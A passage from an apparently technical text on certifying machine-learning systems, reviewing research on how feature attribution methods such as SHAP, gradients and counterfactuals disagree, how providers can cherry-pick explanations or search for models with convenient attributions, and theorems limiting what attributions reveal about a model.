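| Method | Baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Top feature |
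|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(0, 0)$ | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 3 | $x_2$ |

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 3)$. The gradient for each feature is the value of the other one, so $x_1$ ranks first, with 3 against 2. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, neither feature raises the output on its own, so integrated gradients and Shapley values split the output of 6 equally. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, the output rises by 5. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 if it changes before $x_2$ and 3 if it changes after, so its average contribution is 2. The same calculation gives 3 for $x_2$, which now ranks first.

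Every number in the table is correct. For any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give

$$a_1 - a_2 = 2b_2 - 3b_1$$

so whoever chooses the baseline can put either feature first. With $(0, 1)$, for example, $x_1$ gets 4 and $x_2$ gets 2.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often attribution methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial services companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. All but one thought it pointless to compare the numbers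 themselves, since these mean different things in LIME and SHAP.

The team turned these criteria into six measures. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest attributions under two methods, feature agreement is

$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one method lists income (+), debts (−) and age (+), and another lists income (+), age (−) and debts (−). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3. The remaining two measures compare how the methods order a set of features the user chooses, either by rank correlation or by the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

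Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to models for four datasets. For COMPAS (seven features) and German Credit (20 features), they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model. They used only LIME and KernelSHAP on the two tree-based models. They also explained predictions from ResNet-18, an image network, and from a network that sorts news sentences by topic.

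On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than the stricter measures, but the team used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random rankings would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

The methods disagreed more on the news sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same rank in both. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions taken from annotated object outlines. An image probably contains only a handful of these regions, which makes agreement easier. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

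On the tabular data, the gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. This follows from their formulas, because SmoothGrad averages gradients, while gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input. An applicant who submits maps from both methods in such a pair provides little more evidence than one map would.

### How practitioners choose

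In a second study, Krishna and colleagues chose pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network that disagreed strongly and showed them to 25 people from universities and companies. About half of the participants had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those in which it appeared.

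They gave three main reasons. In 33% of cases, they considered one method inherently better because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Fourteen participants had seen attribution methods disagree in their own work. Seven chose between them by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with better documentation, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreement, and only two used a measure of explanation quality. These numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition matters for certification because an engineer who keeps the explanation that looks right is selecting for plausibility. A certifier who sees only that explanation cannot tell how many implausible ones the engineer discarded.

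### Wrong answers or different questions

One interpretation is that disagreement reveals error, since two methods that rank the features in opposite orders cannot both be right. Krishna and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that methods may produce "differently false explanations" as models become more complex. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. Some methods also fail when tested on their own, such as Guided Backpropagation, which reconstructs the input image. But random error from too few samples explains little of the disagreement, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

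Alternatively, the methods may be measuring different things. Krishna and colleagues report that Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in 2022 that leading methods all approximate the model locally with a linear function, but use different error measures and neighbourhoods. In the product example, the gradient describes an infinitely small neighbourhood of $(2, 3)$, while Shapley values use the corners of the rectangle between that point and the baseline.

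Such disagreements occur even with a model that anyone can read. In the linear model with one bright and one dark pixel, the gradient ranks the dark pixel first because changing it by one unit affects the output more, while gradient times input ranks the bright pixel first because it contributes more to this output. Two attributions can also give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. An income of €40,000 counts in a loan applicant's favour if the baseline is €30,000, but counts against the applicant if the baseline is €50,000.

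Methods also differ in how they remove a feature. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) lists several options, including setting the feature to a baseline value, sampling a value that fits the other features, and retraining the model without it. These options can give different results for the helicopter detector that relies only on the blurred sky, if every photograph that shows a clear helicopter also has a blurred sky. If a tester sets the blur to zero, the score drops sharply. If the tester samples a sky that fits the helicopter, the sky is blurred again and the score stays the same. If the tester retrains the detector without the sky, it learns to use the helicopter's shape and scores just as well.

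An engineer should use one of the last two options to find out whether the sky contains any information that the shape lacks. To find out whether this detector relies on the sky, a certifier needs the first option, because the others would make the sky look unimportant.

More of the measured disagreement probably comes from methods answering different questions than from errors. This only partly reassures a certifier, because a bar chart labelled "feature importance" does not show which question the method answered. Krishna and colleagues, following Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, advise defining the goal first and then using the method that best meets it. This requires a way to measure how well a method meets the goal.

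### Measures of faithfulness disagree as well

The many measures of faithfulness conflict much as the attribution methods do. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score holds when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness measures whether the score falls when those features are removed. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the change in score when the input is perturbed.

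Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a detector's score is $0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for the rotor, tail boom and landing skids, and each equals 1 because all three are fully visible. One explanation names the rotor and another names the skids. The rotor alone gives a score of 0.6 and the skids alone give 0.4, so the rotor explanation is better on sufficiency. But removing the rotor leaves the score at 1, because the tail boom still contributes the full 0.6, while removing the skids lowers the score to 0.6. The skids explanation is therefore better on comprehensiveness.

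Infidelity can even contradict itself when the tester changes the disturbances. It is the average of

$$\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2$$

where $\phi$ is the attribution, which it treats as a set of slopes, and $I$ is the disturbance. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the gradient has slopes $(3, 2)$. Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$, divided by the distance each feature travels, have slopes $(1.5, 1)$. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the output falls by 6. The gradient predicts exactly that, and integrated gradients predict 3. If the tester sets both to zero, the output again falls by 6, but now integrated gradients are exact and the gradient predicts 12.

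Barr, Fatsi and colleagues documented similar conflicts experimentally in a 2023 paper, which Shanklin and colleagues cite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate only weakly, so one often ranks a method highest while another ranks it lowest. The paper recommends using several diverse measures and reporting where they conflict.

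It is important to use measures that work in different ways. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures that work alike, such as those that alter an image pixel by pixel, tend to produce similar rankings. An applicant who reports good scores on several similar measures therefore provides little more evidence than one who reports a good score on a single measure.

The baseline matters here too, because most measures use one to remove features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) stresses that this choice has a significant effect on the score. In the product example, replacing $x_1$ with its baseline value lowers the output by $6 - 3b_1$, and replacing $x_2$ lowers it by $6 - 2b_2$. These drops differ by $2b_2 - 3b_1$, the same as the two attributions. If the applicant uses the same baseline for the explanation and for comprehensiveness, the measure will confirm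 whichever ranking that baseline produced.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of important features could mean that the features suffice for the output, that the output depends on them, or that the attributions predict changes in it. Until someone specifies which meaning is intended, evaluators cannot use a good faithfulness score to choose between two methods that disagree.

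### When the chooser has an interest in the answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative situations with adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model has no reason to prefer a flattering explanation, but a bank that has to explain a loan refusal to a customer who may contest it benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge. The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model, and the reference data without forging anything.

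Explanations of the same prediction can change with the choice of method, model and reference data. Four methods produced clearly different feature rankings for one prediction by the same model on the Adult Income data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest performed comparably and agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. In a toy example, changing only SHAP's reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. This sensitivity also makes choosing the reference data selectively an effective attack.

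One of their results is troubling for SHAP itself. They trained one classifier to 96% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP explanations they show for the two are hard to tell apart. This is only an illustration on one dataset, but it resembles a failure of the label test for saliency maps.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner has to query the model to check whether an explanation relates to it at all. An examiner who can query the model can also test it directly for discrimination or other faults, and at that point, they write, "the explanations are useless". They therefore advise examiners to ignore the explanations that the provider supplies.

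This goes too far for explanations that the examiner produces. Direct tests need a hypothesis, and nobody would have tested the husky classifier for snow without some reason to suspect that snow mattered. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is who designs and runs them. Certification is also less adversarial than a disputed loan, because an aircraft manufacturer does not want its detector to fail in service. But the manufacturer does want approval, and by the time it prepares the file, it has usually invested too much in the detector to choose neutrally which explanation to include.

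### Searching for a convenient model

An applicant can keep the explanation method fixed and look for a different model. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one with a significant result. They used automated machine learning, which trains many models with different settings, on 23 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they took the feature that SHAP ranked first for a standard random forest, then looked for a more accurate model in which that feature ranked below the top three.

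An hour of ordinary search for accuracy alone found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For roughly another third, almost every more accurate model met the condition, so an engineer could accidentally drop a feature from the top three just by improving on the random forest.

Sharma and colleagues then built a search that optimised accuracy and SHAP values together. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them and ten seconds or less for four. But when the team tried to shrink the attribution of each of the top four features in every dataset, 12 hours of search found no acceptable model for 20 of the 92 features.

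Redundancy explains the difference. If two features carry the same information, a model can use either without losing accuracy, but it becomes less accurate if it drops a feature that is independent of all the others. A shortcut such as the sky behind a helicopter is redundant almost by definition. The accuracy requirement was also lenient, since the models only had to beat a random forest with default settings. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used the technique in practice.

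This kind of search is plainly misleading in scientific work. On heart disease data, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height, so a researcher could publish either result. It is less clearly misleading in certification, because the explanation might be right about the submitted model. If a search for low attributions to the sky finds a detector that really ignores the sky, the search has improved the product.

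The trouble is that the search also finds detectors for which the explanation happens to be wrong. Suppose that a method gives a reassuring explanation for 90% of sound detectors and 10% of those that rely on the sky. One such explanation has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose the applicant trains 20 detectors and submits the one with the best explanation. If all 20 rely on the sky and the method errs independently on each, the probability of at least one reassuring explanation is

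$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

With 20 sound detectors it is nearly 1, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the ratio would fall less, but the certifier cannot estimate the ratio without knowing how many detectors the applicant tried.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data run a similar search and plot the explanations of all the resulting models. A reported value far in the tail of this distribution would be evidence of selection, but not proof, because the reviewer's models may not be typical of those a competent engineer would train.

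### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Selection is equally hard to detect when the model stays fixed. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have secured the loan, without mentioning that being male would have been enough. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each individual in the German Credit data, so a provider has many to choose from.

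Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the criterion that the provider uses. The provider can avoid detection by choosing which criterion to state after it has picked the explanation. In their example, a bank can justify either of two explanations with a standard criterion. The first raises a woman's income and changes her gender, while the second changes her income, age and type of employment. If the bank claims to minimise the number of changes, it has to report the first. If it claims to minimise the total distance after rescaling the features, it has to report the second, which has a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first.

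The researchers also simulated an auditor who has the provider's code and random seeds. The simulated provider used the Adult Income data and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could see that it had not always done so. When it claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the first ten cases all looked consistent, but eight cases showed a discrepancy in a check of 100.

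The selection is harder to detect for an auditor without the seeds, because ordinary variation between runs can hide it. Hinns and colleagues ran the software with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation method, each time with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, explanations changed fewer features on average with the ban than without it, although one would expect the ban to force more changes. This happened because the software stops at the first explanation that works.

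These experiments cover counterfactuals and mainly one piece of software, but the same problem applies equally to attributions. An auditor who reproduces the reported explanation knows that the stated procedure can produce it, but not how many other procedures the provider tried.

### Fixing the method in advance

An obvious remedy is to commit to the method, baseline and settings before anyone sees a result. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on standard procedures for each field and that providers use seeds declared beforehand. Sharma and colleagues propose that analysts register their plans, if the plans cover the whole range of models the search might try.

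That condition matters because fixing only the explanation method leaves the applicant free to search for a convenient model and gives that search a precise target. Bordt and colleagues add that even an examiner who sees everything, including the source code and training data, would struggle to object. If an architecture works well on the applicant's data, the examiner has no basis for calling it inappropriate, even though another would have led to a different explanation. A certifier can keep its choice of method secret until the model is final and also require a log of every model the applicant trained.

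Such rules would largely prevent selection. In the calculation with 20 detectors, they would raise the likelihood ratio from about 1.1 back to 9. But the 9 depends on the assumption that the method seldom produces reassuring explanations for a faulty detector, which no rule about timing can ensure. A certifier who commits to Guided Backpropagation a year in advance will still get outlines of helicopters from both sound and faulty detectors. Likewise, committing to the baseline $(1, 1)$ in the product example ensures that $x_2$ ranks first but gives no reason to prefer that baseline to $(0, 1)$.

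The choice therefore needs a justification, and Shanklin and colleagues show how far one is possible for American credit notices. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding them by using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The official interpretation of the rules gives the example of comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help people see where they fell short. Both points favour a reference close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, though its own illustration uses a much stronger profile.

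The rules give less guidance when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

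Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place. The notice would therefore mention neither factor.

A certifier can often state its question more precisely than a credit regulator can. To test the claim that a detector does not rely on the sky, the certifier can keep the helicopter, replace the sky with other realistic skies rather than use a black image as the baseline, and measure how the detector's score changes. Any large change contradicts the claim, so the certifier doesn't need to divide a joint effect between helicopter and sky. It can use attributions to decide which other parts of the image to alter next.

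## Mathematical limits on what an attribution reveals about a model

Fixing the method and baseline in advance stops an applicant from choosing among explanations, but the resulting explanation may still reveal very little about the model. An attribution reduces a model with perhaps millions of weights to one number per feature, so many different models share the same attribution. A certifier can learn from it only what those models have in common.

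Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how much an attribution reveals about a model. The limits they found apply even if the provider is honest and the software computes every explanation exactly, so manipulation and sampling error don't cause them.

### Models that share an explanation

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the model $f$ could be, given what the certifier already knows. It might contain all decision trees with at most three levels of questions, for example. Learning the model's score at an input $x_0$ narrows the set to

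$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\}$$

and learning the explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrows it further to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0) \,\}$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match random labels, on average:

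$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(z_i)\right]$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with one function has a complexity of 0, because a single function matches random labels no better than chance.

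Suppose the certifier knows that $f(x) = wx$ for some $w$ between −1 and 1, and that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The score at $x_0 = 0$ is 0 for every $w$, so knowing the score rules out none of these functions. With $n = 1$, the complexity is still the average of $|z_1|$, which is 0.5. The gradient is $w$, so knowing the gradient leaves only one function and reduces the complexity to 0.

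An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree's score is constant except where it jumps at a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A reported gradient of zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly there. Moving such a threshold slightly need not change the tree's answers on the random inputs, so the remaining trees can match random labels as well as the full set can.

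An explanation that only repeats the model's score is perfectly faithful but uninformative. An edge detector's output is also uninformative about a model, because it is the same for every model.

### Gradients and curvature

Gradients are uninformative for large classes of functions. Günther and colleagues proved this for the class of all differentiable functions with scores between −1 and 1. Suppose a function $g$ has the right score at $x_0$ and matches the random labels. The random inputs almost never coincide with $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can replace $g$ with the true model $f$ near the centre of the ball and join the two smoothly before its edge. The resulting function has the model's gradient at $x_0$ and matches the random labels exactly as well as $g$ did.

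Two functions can have identical gradient explanations at one input and still lead to opposite decisions at another. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x - 50x^3$, and suppose a system reports a helicopter whenever the score is positive. At 0, both functions have value 0 and slope 1, so their gradient explanations are identical. At 0.2, $f$ gives 0.2 and $g$ gives $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, so only a system using $f$ reports a helicopter.

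The gradient becomes informative if the certifier also knows how quickly it can change. Let $\beta$ be a limit on curvature, meaning that the slopes at two points differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. Every function $h$ within this limit satisfies

$$h(x_0 + t) \;\geq\; h(x_0) + h'(x_0)\,t - \frac{\beta}{2}\,t^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, any function with value 0 and slope 1 at 0 must be at least $0.2 - 0.04 = 0.16$ at 0.2. This rules out $g$, whose curvature reaches 60 at that point. Any curvature limit below 10 would guarantee a positive score at 0.2.

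Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative in any number of dimensions if both the gradient and its rate of change have known upper bounds. A bound on the gradient alone is not enough. The rippled helicopter detector relies on the sky but has the gradient of a detector that relies on the shape. Its gradient is never longer than about 2.2, but its curvature reaches 200. Knowing that a model is simple on a large scale is not enough either. If a function can deviate from a straight line by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its gradient at one point may describe only a tiny ripple.

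Good test results do not provide the missing knowledge either. The ball in the proof can be small enough to exclude every test image as well as every random input, so the patched function would have the same test scores. An applicant's high accuracy and gradient map therefore give the certifier no reason to assume that the map applies to any other image.

The applicant could instead limit the curvature only near the explained input. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that the gradients at any two points within distance $r$ of $x_0$ differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those points. Such explanations are informative for all functions with a known limit on the gradient. In the example, a radius of 0.3 with $\delta = 2$ would guarantee the same 0.16 without restricting the model's behavior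 outside that radius.

Any reduction in complexity, however small, makes an explanation "informative", though. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 values. Changing each of them by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance $t$ of about 3.9, so the curvature term $\frac{\beta}{2}t^2$ is about $7.5\beta$. To predict the new score to within 0.1 from the gradient, the certifier would need a curvature limit $\beta$ of about 0.013. Günther and colleagues leave open which limits would make explanations useful in practice.

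### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP also has this problem, even though it queries the model far from the explained input. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average score and its scores at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features are continuous, a random input almost never shares a feature value with $x_0$.

A decision tree of unlimited depth can match the labels of random inputs without changing the SHAP values at $x_0$. It can place a tiny box around each input, match the label there, and keep the boxes away from every point that shares a feature value with $x_0$. It can then adjust its score in another region to restore the average. SHAP values are therefore uninformative for the class of all such trees. The result also holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, which is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's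 contribution to such a model exactly, relative to that contribution's average.

Limiting the tree's depth can make SHAP informative. A tree with $K$ levels divides the inputs into at most $2^K$ boxes. If matching the random labels uses all of them, none is left to restore the tree's average score, so SHAP is informative when the number of random inputs $n$ is large enough.

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee the decision, such as "income above €30,000 and no late payments". An anchor's precision is the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision. At a precision of 95%, the exceptions in a deep tree can fall anywhere the rule applies, so the anchor is uninformative. At 100%, the anchor describes the model's behaviour over a whole region and is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

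A counterfactual explanation gives an input that receives a different decision. If it is the closest such input, no smaller change would reverse the decision, so the explanation also describes a region around the original input where the decision stays the same. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input without verifying that it is the closest.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
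|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited gradient and curvature |
| Gradient with attested local stability | – | functions with limited gradient |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | – | trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | trees of any depth, all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
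| Closest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An explanation can be informative without answering the certifier's question. The proof for SHAP on shallow trees uses only the fact that the attributions reveal the model's average score, which does not show whether a detector relies on the sky.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked more specifically how a model's output responds when one feature changes by up to $\delta$ from its current value. They considered every attribution method that is complete (the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as if its own function were the whole model. SHAP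 and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose sky blur runs from 0 to 1, the photograph being explained has a blur of 0.8, and the baseline is 0. If blur is the model's only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal $f(0.8) - f(0)$. The table gives the scores of three such detectors, which are linear between the listed points.

| Detector | Score at 0 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Attribution of blur | Response near 0.8 |
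|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | strong |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

P and Q have the same attribution, although only Q responds to small changes in blur. P and R behave identically near the photograph but have different attributions. Because of linearity, adding separate functions for the rotor and the tail boom would not change any of these values.

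Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution and any behaviour within the chosen range, some model has both. The proof requires the baseline to include values outside that range, as a black image or a typical set of background data does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

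Now suppose a certifier uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to the feature. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. Both refer to the worst model of each kind. The main theorem is

$$\text{sensitivity} \;\leq\; 1 - \text{specificity}$$

The two sides are equal for a certifier who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin. Dividing the left side by the right gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1, so in the worst case the attribution is not evidence of a response.

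The gradient does better on this question when the changes are small. At 0.8 it is 0 for P and R and 2.5 for Q, correctly identifying Q as the detector that responds. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always make this distinction if the changes are small enough, while SHAP and integrated gradients may still fail because they depend on the distant baseline. The faster the slope can change, the smaller the changes must be, so the gradient is uninformative when curvature has no limit.

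### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether the problem disappears for less extreme models. In one example, the models have the form $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline data have mean 0 and mean square 1/2. At $x = 1$ the attribution is $a/2 - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2, which happens with probability about 0.29. They proved for a family of such models that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

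They also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origin of wines, and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The other was to predict whether the output would vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, all the methods were close to random. Results were similar for ranges from 1% to 50%.

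The image results have limited relevance to a certifier because the features were single pixels, and a certifier would ask about whole regions such as the sky or the fuselage. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test groups. SHAP is also not designed to predict the effect of a 10% change, because it compares an input with a baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the results. A certifier makes the same inference when concluding from a low attribution that the sky doesn't affect a detector's output.

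### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose that a feature can change by up to $\delta$, and that the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the feature. To find out whether the output ever changes by $\varepsilon$ or more, a tester picks $n$ random values in the range and checks the output at each. A change of that size has to build up and fade gradually, so it affects a sizeable part of the range. The test never raises a false alarm about a model that does not respond at all, and its sensitivity is

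$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five queries have about a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and at that rate 20 features would take about 200 million.

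A certifier should therefore vary a few meaningful properties, such as the blur or brightness of the sky, rather than thousands of separate pixels. The certifier also needs a justified value for $L$, the limit on how fast the output can change. If the output could change 100 times as fast, testing one feature would take nearly 600 queries instead of five. Without any limit, the detector might respond only within a range so narrow that the queries miss it.

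Direct queries thus also depend on an assumption about how quickly the model's output can change, but their results address the certifier's question. Assuming a limited rate of change makes the direct test work, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem on the limits of SHAP and integrated gradients still holds under that assumption.

### What would justify relying on an attribution

These theorems concern the worst model in a class, and an applicant could reasonably object that a certifier does not need a method that works for every conceivable model. Most medical tests do not work for every possible patient either, but their error rates in a relevant population are known. The applicant would have to provide equivalent evidence for its explanations by showing that the method gives clearly different results for sound and faulty detectors of the kind its own training process produces.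 Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues measured something similar for ordinary networks, and the results give no reason to presume that SHAP or integrated gradients would pass.

The difficulties also arise with ordinary functions. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its positive result for attributions to whole groups suggests that an applicant should treat features that work together, such as the parts of a rotor, as one feature.

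A related objection is that training does not produce arbitrary functions, so a network trained on photographs may be much smoother than the artificial patched functions in the proofs. To use this argument, the applicant would have to name a property that makes the explanation informative and show that the submitted network has it. High accuracy is not such a property. A rectifier network has no finite bound on its curvature unless it is linear, because its slope jumps at every kink. In an experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, slight random noise displaced most of the highest-ranked pixels, which also suggests that ordinary image networks do not have stable gradients.

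However, applicants can design smoother networks. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate. An applicant could train such a network and prove a limit for it, but the limit would also have to be tight enough for the changes that matter. A certifier who wants to know what happens when the whole sky changes learns little from a guarantee that covers only invisible changes to the pixels.

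Training can also produce equally good models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. It proposes combining attributions from several models. That may suit a scientist studying the data, but a certifier approves one particular model, which the combined ranking may not describe. If the applicant retrains the detector, the certifier should not assume that the old explanation still applies, even if the accuracy is unchanged.

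The remaining objections concern the scope of the work by Günther and colleagues, who write mainly about tabular data and judge one explanation at a time. Their mathematics also covers images, since an image is a list of numbers. Exempting images would require showing that photographs provide extra knowledge about the model, not just that they vary in fewer ways than their pixels allow. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, all the data lie on a diagonal line, yet SHAP is uninformative because changing the model's scores away from the line can produce any SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

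Submitting more explanations does not solve the problem by itself. The proof for gradients still works with a thousand explained inputs, because one can alter the function in a tiny ball around each one. More explanations help if the function's curvature is limited. If a function of one feature has a curvature of at most 2, its scores and slopes at five evenly spaced points determine it to within 0.01 everywhere between 0 and 1. With ten features, a grid with the same spacing has almost ten million points and determines the function only to within 0.1. An applicant who relies on many explanations would therefore have to prove a limit on curvature and show that, given this limit, the explained inputs are close enough together to cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

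Explaining one decision can imply something about other inputs, although some defenders of post-hoc explanations would reply that an explanation need only account for that decision. For example, the claim that a detector reported a helicopter because of its rotor implies that the score would have been different for an input without the rotor.

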